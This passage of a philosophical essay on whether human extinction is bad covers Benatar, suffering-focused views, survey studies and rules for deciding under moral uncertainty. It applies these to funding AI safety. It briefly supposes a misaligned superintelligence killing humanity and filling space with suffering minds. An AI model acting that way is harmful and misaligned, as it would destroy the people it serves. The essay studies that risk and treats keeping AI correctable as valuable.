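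People who agree that extinction is bad may still disagree about whether an AI has caused it. Torres points out that Bostrom's broad definition of humanity covers any intelligent life from Earth, so "humanity" would survive if a superintelligence killed every human being and carried on. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres calls the permanent disappearance of our species *terminal* extinction, and calls it *final* extinction if we also leave no successors. Someone who hopes that machines will replace us wants terminal extinction but would dread its being final.

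### The case for an empty world

The best-known argument that people should stop having children comes from David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar starts with an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses it.

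Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a net harm. A person who exists feels pain, which is bad, whereas if they had never existed, the absence of that pain would have been good, so existing is worse in this respect. They also feel pleasure, which is good, but its absence would not have been bad, so Benatar thinks that pleasure gives existing no advantage over never existing.

Benatar's asymmetry is more plausible than the conclusion he draws from it. It can explain why most people think it wrong to create a child whose life would be agony, while few think a couple has a duty to create a child who would be happy. It can also explain why we would be sorry to learn that creatures were suffering on Mars but do not regret that happy Martians never existed.

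Less drastic views can do this too. On Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, for instance, the couple has no duty to have the happy child, but its life can still be worth starting. Benatar's premises also imply that a life of pure bliss with a single pinprick in it would be worse than no life at all. He accepts this, but most people will take it as a sign that one of the premises is false.

Some views reach the same conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, describes Susan, who lives to 75. Most of her life is rather pleasant, but midway through, a psychopath kidnaps her and tortures her for weeks. Suppose we had known this in advance and could have decided whether she would exist. Many people feel that the pleasant decades do not make up for the torture. The feeling is often stronger if the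 suffering and the happiness fall to different people, so that one person suffers immensely all their life while nineteen others live happily.

On the strictest version of this view, a form of *negative utilitarianism*, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, so extinction is better than every future that contains suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly. Rozendal sets the strict versions aside as too counterintuitive for most people and concentrates on moderate ones. For example, if suffering counts ten times as much as equally intense happiness, a future is better than extinction only if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering.

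Whether moderate views condemn extinction therefore depends a lot on the facts, which some people think are grim. Torres, who does not favour extinction but has some sympathy with the arguments for it, lists many figures, including about 735 million malnourished people and 50 million in modern slavery. These are evidence that a great deal is wrong with the world, but they cannot show that most lives are not worth living, because they leave out everything that goes well, and most people with hard lives want to go on living.

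The argument from animals is harder to answer in that way. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, after keeping most of them in miserable conditions. If their suffering matters even roughly as much as ours, humanity may do more harm than good even if nearly every human is happy. Some environmentalists also count the damage people do to species and ecosystems, which they value for their own sake. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for this reason.

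Ending factory farming would spare farmed animals just as well as human extinction would. Wild animals would still starve and be eaten without humans, and humans are the only species that might one day be able to help them.

### Why pessimists may still want safe AI

Few people who would welcome human extinction would welcome the usual scenarios for it. Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, and accepts only dying out. Torres finds that nearly all pro-extinctionists agree, apart from fringe groups such as the Gaia Liberation Front, and that most would want to prevent an AI from slaughtering humanity. Environmentalists among them have a further reason to oppose extinction by AI, since a superintelligence that wanted the Earth's raw materials would probably destroy the forests too.

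Some pessimists might even oppose an early extinction because humanity would die out before it could end all life in the universe. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, thought that people should go on developing science and civilization until they could do that.

People with *downside-focused* views care most about making very bad futures less likely. They mainly fear that humanity, if it survives, will spread suffering on a scale that the Earth alone could never hold. Suppose the future contains 10<sup>16</sup> people, of whom 99% are very happy and 1% are miserable. There would be 100 trillion miserable people, about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. Ben would be delighted with this future, but someone who gives suffering enough extra weight would rather it never happened.

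People with these views lose much less than Ben does if a pandemic ends humanity, but they still have a strong reason to make AI safe. A pandemic that kills everyone leaves an empty planet, whereas an AI that does so may go on to settle space for its own purposes and create vast numbers of suffering minds along the way, perhaps as components of larger systems or as characters in simulations.

However, a near miss in AI alignment could be worse than a complete failure. An AI with goals unrelated to ours might have little use for conscious minds, while one that almost shared our values might fill space with them and get their living conditions slightly wrong. Downside-focused people therefore have most reason to support work that keeps AI systems correctable or rules out the worst failures, and less reason to support work that only makes a good outcome more likely.

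They may also have a reason to prevent pandemics, because most pandemics would not cause extinction. Rozendal argues that a catastrophe that leaves survivors will probably make the long-term future worse, and reports that most scholars who have considered the question think a small group could well rebuild. Suppose a pessimist values the future at −100 if no catastrophe happens, −110 if humanity collapses and recovers, and 0 if it goes extinct. If 5% of collapses end in extinction and the rest in recovery, the expected value of a collapse is 0.95 × (−110) = −104.5, so even the pessimist should try to prevent it. This conclusion reverses only if more than about 9% of collapses end in extinction. Nobody knows the true percentage, or how much worse a rebuilt civilization would be, so the argument gives pessimists a reason to hesitate before dismissing pandemic prevention but doesn't prove that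 they should support it.

### What do most people think?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two nuclear wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public and Oxford students. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

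Different groups saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

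| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public and the students, every change to the basic version clearly raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, except sterility in the US sample, where the rise could be due to chance. Most of the existential risk supporters found extinction uniquely bad in both versions they saw, and the small rise between the two could also be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long term. They add that participants who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which may mean that reflection leads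 people towards Parfit's view.

That may be right, but the reminder was one-sided, because people read that the future could be long but not that it could also be horrible. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. Pessimists also think that the value of survival depends on how good the future is, but they expect a bad future, and the utopian version stipulates a good one.

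The percentages also leave out everyone who did not give the expected ranking. In the basic version, this excluded 44 of the 257 British participants and 34 of the 99 students. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins.

The main British result also appeared in the American and student samples. In a later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within about a century would be good or bad, but did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% called it bad, 6% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither.

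They also found that 63% of one American sample, when asked about extinction on its own, agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve first place. Briefly teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes did not lead them to rank extinction higher.

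These surveys can test claims about what people agree on, and a third of participants did not call extinction bad. They cannot settle whether extinction is bad, just as a survey in 1750 could not have settled whether slavery was wrong. Philosophers do treat widely shared intuitions as some evidence about morality. But a few added sentences can reverse the intuition about extinction in a quarter of people, so it is weak evidence for any theory, including Parfit's.

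In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object on political grounds that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism. They argue that most of humanity does not share this outlook and that a small group should not decide for everyone which dangers matter. The survey supports their claim that most people do not share the outlook, although only 28 existential risk supporters answered the key question in its basic version.

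An unrepresentative group can still be right, as epidemiologists can be when they hold unusual views about disease because they have studied it. But people may well take up existential risk because they already find extinction uniquely bad, as Schubert and colleagues suggest. If so, their agreement is not much evidence that they are right.

### Should we keep the choice open?

Bostrom gives a reason to prevent extinction that does not require knowing which of these views is true. He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so there is great *option value* in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. If humanity survived and came to agree with Benatar, it could still stop having children, but extinction could not be reversed if he turned out to be wrong.

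The argument looks very strong if our descendants will choose well. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0. If our descendants could not end a bad future, survival would have an expected value of 0. If they would recognize every bad future and end it in time, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

Rozendal objects that people could end a bad future only if they had both the power to change course and the will to do so for everyone's good. A civilization that wise and well coordinated would rarely end up in a bad future. Pessimists fear futures in which nobody is in control, or in which the people in control do not care. If our descendants would stop only 5% of bad futures, the option is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 rather than 50.

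Even that small benefit may not be a benefit overall. If a small, altruistic group could end a terrible future, a small, ambitious group might be able to end a wonderful one. Losing 5% of good futures this way would exactly cancel the benefit.

The objection succeeds against the claim that survival is valuable simply because it keeps the choice open. Bostrom's version is more careful. He wants a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely, and he asks us to prevent every kind of existential catastrophe. He also warns that gaining powerful technology before we have enough insight might be disastrous. Like extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would close the choice permanently. On this reading, the argument supports institutions that can detect and correct moral mistakes at least as much as it supports survival. It will not reassure people who doubt that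 such institutions will exist, and those people most need a reason to favour survival.

### How much doubt would change the verdict?

Bostrom also suggests that if we are unsure whether something would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to avoid it. His example is a loss of biodiversity that harms nobody. This reasoning applies to extinction only for someone who gives no credence to the view that extinction would be good. Everyone else has to weigh the possibility that it would be bad against the possibility that it would be good.

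Suppose that you have a credence *p* in a pro-extinction view and give the rest to a view that condemns extinction. Let *B* be how much better extinction would be than survival according to the first view, and *L* how much worse it would be according to the second. If you average over the two, extinction comes out better when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If the stakes are equal, you would have to think the pro-extinction view more likely than not. If ten times as much is at stake on that view, a probability of about 9% is enough. If only a hundredth as much is at stake, you would need to be about 99% sure.

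Moral views have no built-in common scale for comparing their stakes. Suppose, adapting an example from Rozendal, that the future contains two happy lives for every equally intense unhappy one. On the total view, each such group of three lives is worth 2 − 1 = +1. A moderate view on which suffering counts ten times as much as happiness can be put on the same scale in at least two ways that preserve this ratio. If happiness counts for a tenth of what it does on the total view, the group is worth 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and you need a credence of 56% in the moderate view before you prefer extinction. If suffering instead counts for ten times what it does on the total view, the group is worth 2 − 10 = −8, and you need only 11%.

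Larger populations do not strengthen the case for preventing extinction, because they multiply the stakes on both views equally. A strict negative utilitarian might say that suffering has infinitely more weight than happiness, so that any credence above zero in their view would decide the matter. Someone who believes that humanity's survival has infinite value could make the same argument for preventing extinction.

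It also matters which views count toward *p*. Benatar thinks an empty world would be better, but he forbids killing people to bring it about, so high credence in his view is no reason to let a hostile AI kill everyone. Only views on which an empty world is worth the killing count against preventing a violent extinction, and few philosophers hold such a view. If you give these views 5% credence, they will change the verdict only if you also think at least nineteen times as much is at stake on them as on the views that condemn extinction.

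## What follows from maximizing expected choiceworthiness?

The last section averaged the stakes over two views, one that condemns extinction and one that welcomes it. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness extends this averaging to any number of theories and options. It gives existential safety some of the strongest support of any method for deciding under moral uncertainty.

### Averaging over theories

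The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

EC(*A*) = *P*(*T*<sub>1</sub>) × *C*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *P*(*T*<sub>2</sub>) × *C*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + … + *P*(*T<sub>n</sub>*) × *C<sub>n</sub>*(*A*),

where *P*(*T*) is your credence in a theory and *C*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of the option on that theory. You should choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose Clara, the committee member who is unsure which moral theory is true, must choose between three AI programmes. Safety funds research on keeping future AI systems under human control. Present helps people whom AI systems are already harming. Joint funds testing and incident reporting, which would help somewhat with both problems. The credences and scores in the table are invented.

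| Theory | Credence | Safety | Present | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30% | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Person-affecting view | 25% | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Rights-based view | 30% | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Heritage and virtue | 15% | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 303.8 | 6.35 | 155.35 |

Safety's expected choiceworthiness is 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 9 = 303.8, and 300 of that comes from the total view. Safety wins easily, even though Clara has 55% credence in theories on which it is the worst of the three options. If she lowered her credence in the total view and raised her others in proportion, Safety would still win until her credence in the total view fell to about 0.44%. Joint would win between about 0.44% and 0.11%, and Present would win below that.

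By Bostrom's figures, more than a million times as much is at stake under the total view as under the person-affecting view, so a score of 1,000 is modest by comparison.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts, which people usually handle by averaging. Even if moral truths are necessary truths, it still makes sense to assign them probabilities, as it does for the digits of π, which are also necessary. If you haven't worked out the 1,000th digit, it is reasonable to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if that digit is a 7.

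They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat chickens if chickens are persons. She doubts that they are, but cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

Following the most probable theory instead would give Clara no answer, because the total view and the rights-based view are tied at 30%. If she counted Kantian and libertarian versions of the rights-based view as separate theories, the total view would become the most probable. It is hard to see why a decision about AI policy should depend on how she divides up the theories.

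### A wide margin is not lexical priority

Safety wins by a wide margin in the table, but it does not have lexical priority. If its score on the total view were 501 instead of 1,000, Safety would still do slightly more for the long run than Joint, so anyone who gave the long run lexical priority would still choose it. But Joint would have the higher average, 155.35 to 154.1, because Safety's small advantage on the total view would no longer make up for its lower scores on the person-affecting and rights-based views. Present could also win if its scores on the other three theories were about 53 times as high.

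Survival gets lexical priority only if Clara gives some credence, however small, to a theory on which it has infinite or lexically higher value. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on that view, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die.

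However, absolutist theories do not all favour the same option. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Each of his options is then infinitely bad on one theory and may be infinitely good on another, so the averages are undefined and the rule cannot rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks" the rule. Clara faces the same problem if she has some credence in a theory on which humanity's survival may never be traded for anything else, and some in a theory on which a government may never neglect an injustice it could correct.

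The averages become usable again if each option gets two scores, with the second used only to break ties in the first. Suppose Clara has 1% credence in a theory that gives Safety a first score of 1, and 2% in a theory that gives Present a first score of 1. All other first scores are 0. Present wins with an average first score of 0.02 to Safety's 0.01, and the other 97% of her credence makes no difference. If her credence in the second theory were 0.5% instead, Safety would win. So whether existential safety gets lexical priority would depend on a comparison between two theories that Clara thinks are almost certainly false.

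The main reply from MacAskill and colleagues is that the problem also arises with uncertainty about ordinary facts, since nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. They also suggest that an absolutist theory may rank acts without measuring how much better one is than another, in which case Doug could count its ranking like a ranked ballot in an election.

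Doug may also have matched up the two theories wrongly. He assumed that they agree about the value of a life, but they might instead agree about the wrongness of a lie. If a lie scores −1 on absolutism, the lie that saves ten people might then score +99 on utilitarianism, on the same scale. Doug should tell it if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues find the original way of matching the theories more natural but aren't certain of it, so they recommend that Doug divide his credence between the two ways.

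### Who sets the scale?

Doug's problem shows that the result depends heavily on how theories are matched, and this is also true when all the stakes are finite. On the rights-based view, the gain from moving from Safety to Present is 1.5 times as large as the gain from moving from Safety to Joint. Scores of 4 for Safety, 10 for Present and 8 for Joint represent this, but so do 400, 1,000 and 800. If Clara multiplies all her rights-based scores by 100, Safety still has the highest expected choiceworthiness, but Joint does if she multiplies them by 200, and Present does at 300.

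This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and if no fact determines the right multiplier, the rule has no answer to give.

When two theories agree about the value of something, that agreement can sometimes be used to put them on a common scale. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, do this for the total view and a person-affecting view. Both views count improvements to the lives of people who already exist, and they disagree only about whether other people count as well, so it is natural to give an extra year of healthy life for a living person the same value on both. On this scale, Clara's total-view score for Present is too low. It should be about 8 before counting any effects on the future, but correcting it would add only 1.8 to Present's average.

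Where theories have less in common, MacAskill and colleagues rely on intuitions about cases. They consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give a large share of their income to save distant strangers, at a cost of about $3,200 per life. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save $3,200. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be wrong even if spending the money gave only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child, but they are less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So if Singer is right, failing to give is perhaps 10 to 100 times as bad as giving needlessly would be if he is wrong. Someone with more than 10% credence in his view should therefore give, and someone with less than 1% need not.

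This is a sensible way to proceed, but it leaves a tenfold range even in a familiar case. Clara's decision is more sensitive to the scaling. Joint overtakes Safety when she multiplies the rights-based scores by about 125, and Present overtakes Joint at about 249, so a tenfold range could easily include all three verdicts.

MacAskill and colleagues also think such comparisons rest on a single scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any theory. On this view, utilitarianism is a family of theories that rank options the same way but differ in how much everything matters. Comparing utilitarianism with a rights-based view means deciding how much credence to give each member of each family.

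Your reasons for taking a theory seriously can help with this. Suppose you have always cared most about your own relatives, and then begin to suspect that everyone counts equally. If your reason is that it seems arbitrary which people happen to be your relatives, you should probably value strangers as much as you already value your family. If you found the impartial theory more elegant, you might instead value your family only as much as you already value strangers. Someone who comes to care about future people because a date of birth seems arbitrary has a similar reason to value their lives as highly as those of people alive now.

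### What a large future does to the average

Greaves and Ord show that as the possible future population grows, the total view tends to dominate expected choiceworthiness. They compare a safe policy with one that makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small chance of extinction.

On the total view, the safe policy's advantage keeps growing as the possible population grows. Some of the other views favour the risky policy, but never by more than a fixed amount. On a person-affecting view, the benefit to living people is the same however many others might follow. On an average view, extra people cannot raise the average above their own level of wellbeing. So if you have any credence in the total view, the safe policy has the higher expected choiceworthiness once the possible population is large enough.

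To see whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. They also suppose that the present generation can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, a sacrifice equivalent to seven million lives. The future would contain 70 trillion people, so the cut in risk saves 700 million lives in expectation. The sacrifice is therefore a net gain of 693 million lives on the total view and a loss of seven million on the person-affecting view. It has the higher expected choiceworthiness if your credence in the total view is more than about 1% of your credence in the person-affecting view.

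They do a similar calculation for settling 100,000 other planets if doing so would make people on Earth 10% worse off for a century. Here the stakes are about 100 million times as high on the total view as on the person-affecting view.

These results depend on the future being long as well as large. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, as in Thorstad's more pessimistic model, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, or 28 billion more people. Cutting the immediate risk by one in 100,000 then saves 280,000 lives in expectation, but the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, so even a firm believer in the total view should reject it. Moral uncertainty cannot justify a sacrifice that is not worth making on any of the theories.

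The total view also doesn't dominate some theories, because their stakes grow with the population too. Suppose you have 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view with a welfare threshold of 20. Greaves and Ord show that this is equivalent to 50% credence in a single critical-level view with a threshold of 4. If future people will mostly have a welfare level of 60, the combined view strongly favours survival. If their welfare level will be 3, it favours extinction, and more strongly the more people there would be.

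Greaves and Ord doubt that the stakes on any serious theory outside this family could grow with population size as fast as they do on the total view. But their list omits suffering-focused views, on which a larger future can be worse. Anyone who gives such a view much credence cannot assume that a large future population settles the matter in favour of survival.

### Insurance or fanaticism?

Many people will think that these results discredit the rule. It seems absurd to act on a theory you think is almost certainly false just because its stakes are so large. Greaves and Ord accept this objection in extreme cases. If you are more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a faint suspicion that it might be wonderful should not lead you to do it.

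But Greaves and Ord think that decisions about extinction are more like insuring a home, which people do even though the chance that they will ever claim is well below 1%. Every theory about the value of populations has some implausible implication, so an honest inquirer should probably give the total view and similar views at least 1% credence. They add that most people already think extinction would be very bad, so following the total view here overrides only mild preferences.

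They are right about the credence, since the total view is one of the few such theories that many philosophers hold. Clara may find the second point less reassuring, because if the committee funds Safety, people whose rights AI systems are violating will get nothing from it, and that is a serious loss on the rights-based view.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, supports the objection with a case in which you have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

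| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The rule tells you to choose B, although you are 99.999% sure that you ought to choose A.

Clara is not in this position, because her credence in the total view is 30%. But if large stakes can decide the matter at 30%, they can also do so at much lower credences, and they need not favour Safety. On MacAskill and colleagues' account, there is a version of the rights-based view on which everything matters a million times as much. Baker argues that such versions are hard to rule out, since they give the same verdicts as the ordinary theory and explain them in the same way. If Clara gave this version a credence of just 0.1%, it would add 4,000 to Safety, 10,000 to Present and 8,000 to Joint, and Present would win easily.

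A supporter of Safety could respond with an equally inflated total view, but then the committee's choice would depend on how much credence Clara gives to wildly exaggerated versions of ordinary theories. Greaves and Ord reasonably suggest keeping such credences very low, but it is hard to say how low they need to be.

One of the repairs Baker considers is to make the rule averse to moral risk by putting the scores through a function that levels off as they get higher. He uses 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which hardly changes small scores but never rises above 100. This gives the sensible answer in his own case. In Clara's case, the averages become 33.8 for Safety, 6.3 for Present and 35.3 for Joint, so the rule chooses Joint.

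But Joint wins for a poor reason. The function turns both 500 and 1,000 into almost exactly 100, even though Safety does twice as much good as Joint on the total view. Baker makes the same objection using a choice in which one theory has 100,000 at stake and the other 10,000. Since the two theories are almost equally probable, the one with more at stake should decide the choice, but the function treats the stakes as equal. He adds that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how much moral risk to accept, and using the ceiling assumes one answer.

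Another repair is to ignore any theory you know to be false. This may let you refuse a stranger who promises you astronomical rewards for your wallet, but it doesn't exclude the total view, because nobody *knows* that view is false.

Defenders of the rule can point out that non-fanatical rules also have strange consequences. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, cite Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who showed that a rule that is never fanatical must either sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow that A is better than B and B is better than C without A being better than C.

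MacAskill and colleagues again reply that fanaticism is a general problem about uncertainty. Baker doubts that solutions from elsewhere will carry over, for the reasons above. Even if one eventually does, a committee would still lack guidance in the meantime. When MacAskill and colleagues turn to practical ethics, they assume that nobody has a small enough credence in a high-stakes theory for fanaticism to arise. Baker says that someone who accepted fanaticism would have to make studying high-stakes theories a top priority, and would soon leave philosophy for comparative religion and mysticism.

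Clara's choice therefore shouldn't count as *moral* fanaticism, because she has 30% credence in the total view. But that credence doesn't show that the figure of 1,000 is sound, since nearly all of it may come from a long, safe future that she thinks very unlikely.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Clara can avoid both fanaticism and having to choose a multiplier by rescaling each theory's scores before she averages them. The simplest method gives each theory's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. For example, the rights-based scores run from 4 to 10, so Joint's 8 becomes (8 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.67.

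| Theory | Credence | Safety | Present | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Person-affecting view | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rights-based view | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Heritage and virtue | 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rescaled average | | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Joint now wins because it is fairly good on all four theories. Safety comes last. Clara would need a credence of about 48% in the total view for Safety to win, compared with 0.44% before.

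When theories cannot be compared directly, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale their scores so that each theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their mean. With each theory's mean set at zero and its variance at one, Safety averages −0.22, Present 0.01 and Joint 0.21, so their order is unchanged.

Baker objects that rescaling makes the method insensitive to stakes. He imagines someone who gives equal credence to Singer's demanding morality and to Dudeism, a mock religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should spend far more on helping others than on bowling and cocktails. After rescaling, however, the two views have equal influence on the decision. Similarly, multiplying all of Clara's total-view scores by a million would not change the rescaled table. Baker doubts that any rule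 based on averages can respond to stakes without becoming fanatical.

He overstates a little when he calls the method "entirely insensitive" to intuitive differences in stakes. Rescaling still preserves how options compare *within* a theory, which is why Joint keeps about half of Safety's score on the total view. Clara could also rescale each theory over all the decisions she might ever face, instead of only this one. The total view would then have more influence on decisions about extinction and less on decisions about office furniture. But Greaves and Ord note that such a wide set of decisions is difficult to define precisely. They say that the total view can still dominate under some versions of rescaling, though the conditions for this are more complicated.

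Rescaling over only the available options has a different drawback, because an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth programme, a police state that imprisons suspected AI developers without trial. It scores 900 on the total view, 5 on the person-affecting view, 5 on heritage and virtue, and −1,000 on the rights-based view. The police state comes last, with an average of 0.27. But it stretches the rights-based scale so much that Safety, Present and Joint all score above 0.99 on that view, leaving little difference between them. Safety rises to 0.75 and Joint to 0.73, so Safety wins, and its supporters could improve its chances just by proposing such an option.

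In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes a way to respond to stakes without taking them directly from the theories. For each theory, Clara would ask how much she would want each option if that theory were true, and then average her answers. These answers all measure the strength of one person's desires, so they do not need converting to a common scale. The method also covers moral codes such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid things without scoring them. Clara is not irrational, in Makins's sense, if she does not care a million times as much about something that is a million times as important according to a theory.

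Clara could still choose Safety. Suppose she would want Joint half as much as Safety if the total view were true, and that her other scores already match her desires. Safety then wins if she would give it a score of about 10.3 or more on the total view, barely above the 10 that Present gets on the rights-based view. So at 30% credence in the total view, Safety can win without astronomical stakes.

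This is a good account of how a person can act consistently on what she cares about. Makins agrees that someone can meet that standard and still deserve moral criticism for caring too little. The account is less useful to a committee that spends public money, because its members need to know what they ought to fund, and their desires may be open to the same criticism.

### When giving is permitted but not required

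All these methods give each option a single score on each theory. If Clara became certain of the rights-based view in the table, she would have to choose Present, because it has the highest score. But many people who believe in rights think she may either fund extinction research or help existing victims. Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that no single number can express this, since a rule that picks the highest average leaves people free to choose only when two options tie.

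A defender might answer that a theory can also count the cost to the giver, which would raise the score for keeping one's money. Kaczmarek and Lloyd think this misunderstands what a permission is. If I am permitted to keep my money, I am free to keep it or give it away, but it doesn't follow that I have most reason to keep it.

One proposal, based on the distinction behind Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, is to give each option one score for the strength of the reasons that *require* it and another for the strength of the reasons that *justify* it. An option is then acceptable if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

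In the main example, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you stop it with your legs, which it will crush. You give equal credence to two theories. On a demanding view like Singer's, you must save the five. On the other view, your right over your own body strongly justifies refusing but never requires it. Both views give saving the five a justifying strength and a requiring strength of 5. Refusing has a justifying strength of 0.5 on Singer's view and 10 on the other. The average is 5.25, which exceeds 5, so you may refuse. If there were eight strangers, saving them would have a strength of 8, and you would have to sacrifice your legs.

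Clara can apply this rule by replacing the total view in her table with a Non-Requiring View, again at 30%. The requiring strengths on this view are those of the person-affecting view (5, 8 and 7), while the justifying strengths are 1,000 for Safety, 8 for Present and 500 for Joint. On her other theories the two strengths are equal. The averages are then:

| | Safety | Present | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
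| Expected requiring strength | 5.3 | 8.15 | 7.45 |
| Expected justifying strength | 303.8 | 8.15 | 155.35 |

All three programmes are acceptable. The value of a vast future entitles Clara to choose Safety, but it doesn't oblige her to.

However, if she moves just 0.3 percentage points of her credence from the Non-Requiring View back to the total view, Safety's requiring strength rises above Present's justifying strength, and Present is no longer acceptable. Joint remains acceptable until her credence in the total view reaches about 15%. Kaczmarek and Lloyd acknowledge that their rule, like the one it replaces, is fanatical.

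The rule can also permit too much. Suppose you are certain that there are strong reasons against an act (requiring strength −100) and moderate reasons for the alternative (strength 10). You also have 0.1% credence in a theory on which something justifies the act with a strength of 100,000. The act's expected justifying strength is 100, so the rule permits it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd mention an act that creates many new people, one of whom will have a life not worth living. The rule might permit a reckless gamble on a vast future in the same way.

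They reply that avoiding this result may lead to worse ones elsewhere, and that the mistake may be giving credence to such unusual theories. They add that the act can be permissible and still be much worse than the alternative. That may fairly describe someone who buys a $500 television instead of giving the money to charity, one of their own examples, but it is a weaker defence of a government that gambles with other people's lives.

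## What would a moral parliament decide?

Averaging can let one theory decide the whole budget because its stakes are so large, even if Clara thinks it is probably false. Some philosophers prefer to treat her uncertainty as a political disagreement, in which caring more about an issue doesn't give anyone more votes. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop an idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. On this approach, Clara should imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and then do what the parliament decides.

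### Delegates, deals and votes

If each percentage point of credence gets one seat, Clara's parliament has 30 delegates for the total view, 25 for the person-affecting view, 30 for the rights-based view and 15 for heritage and virtue. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes across issues, propose new options or promise to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome and that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*.

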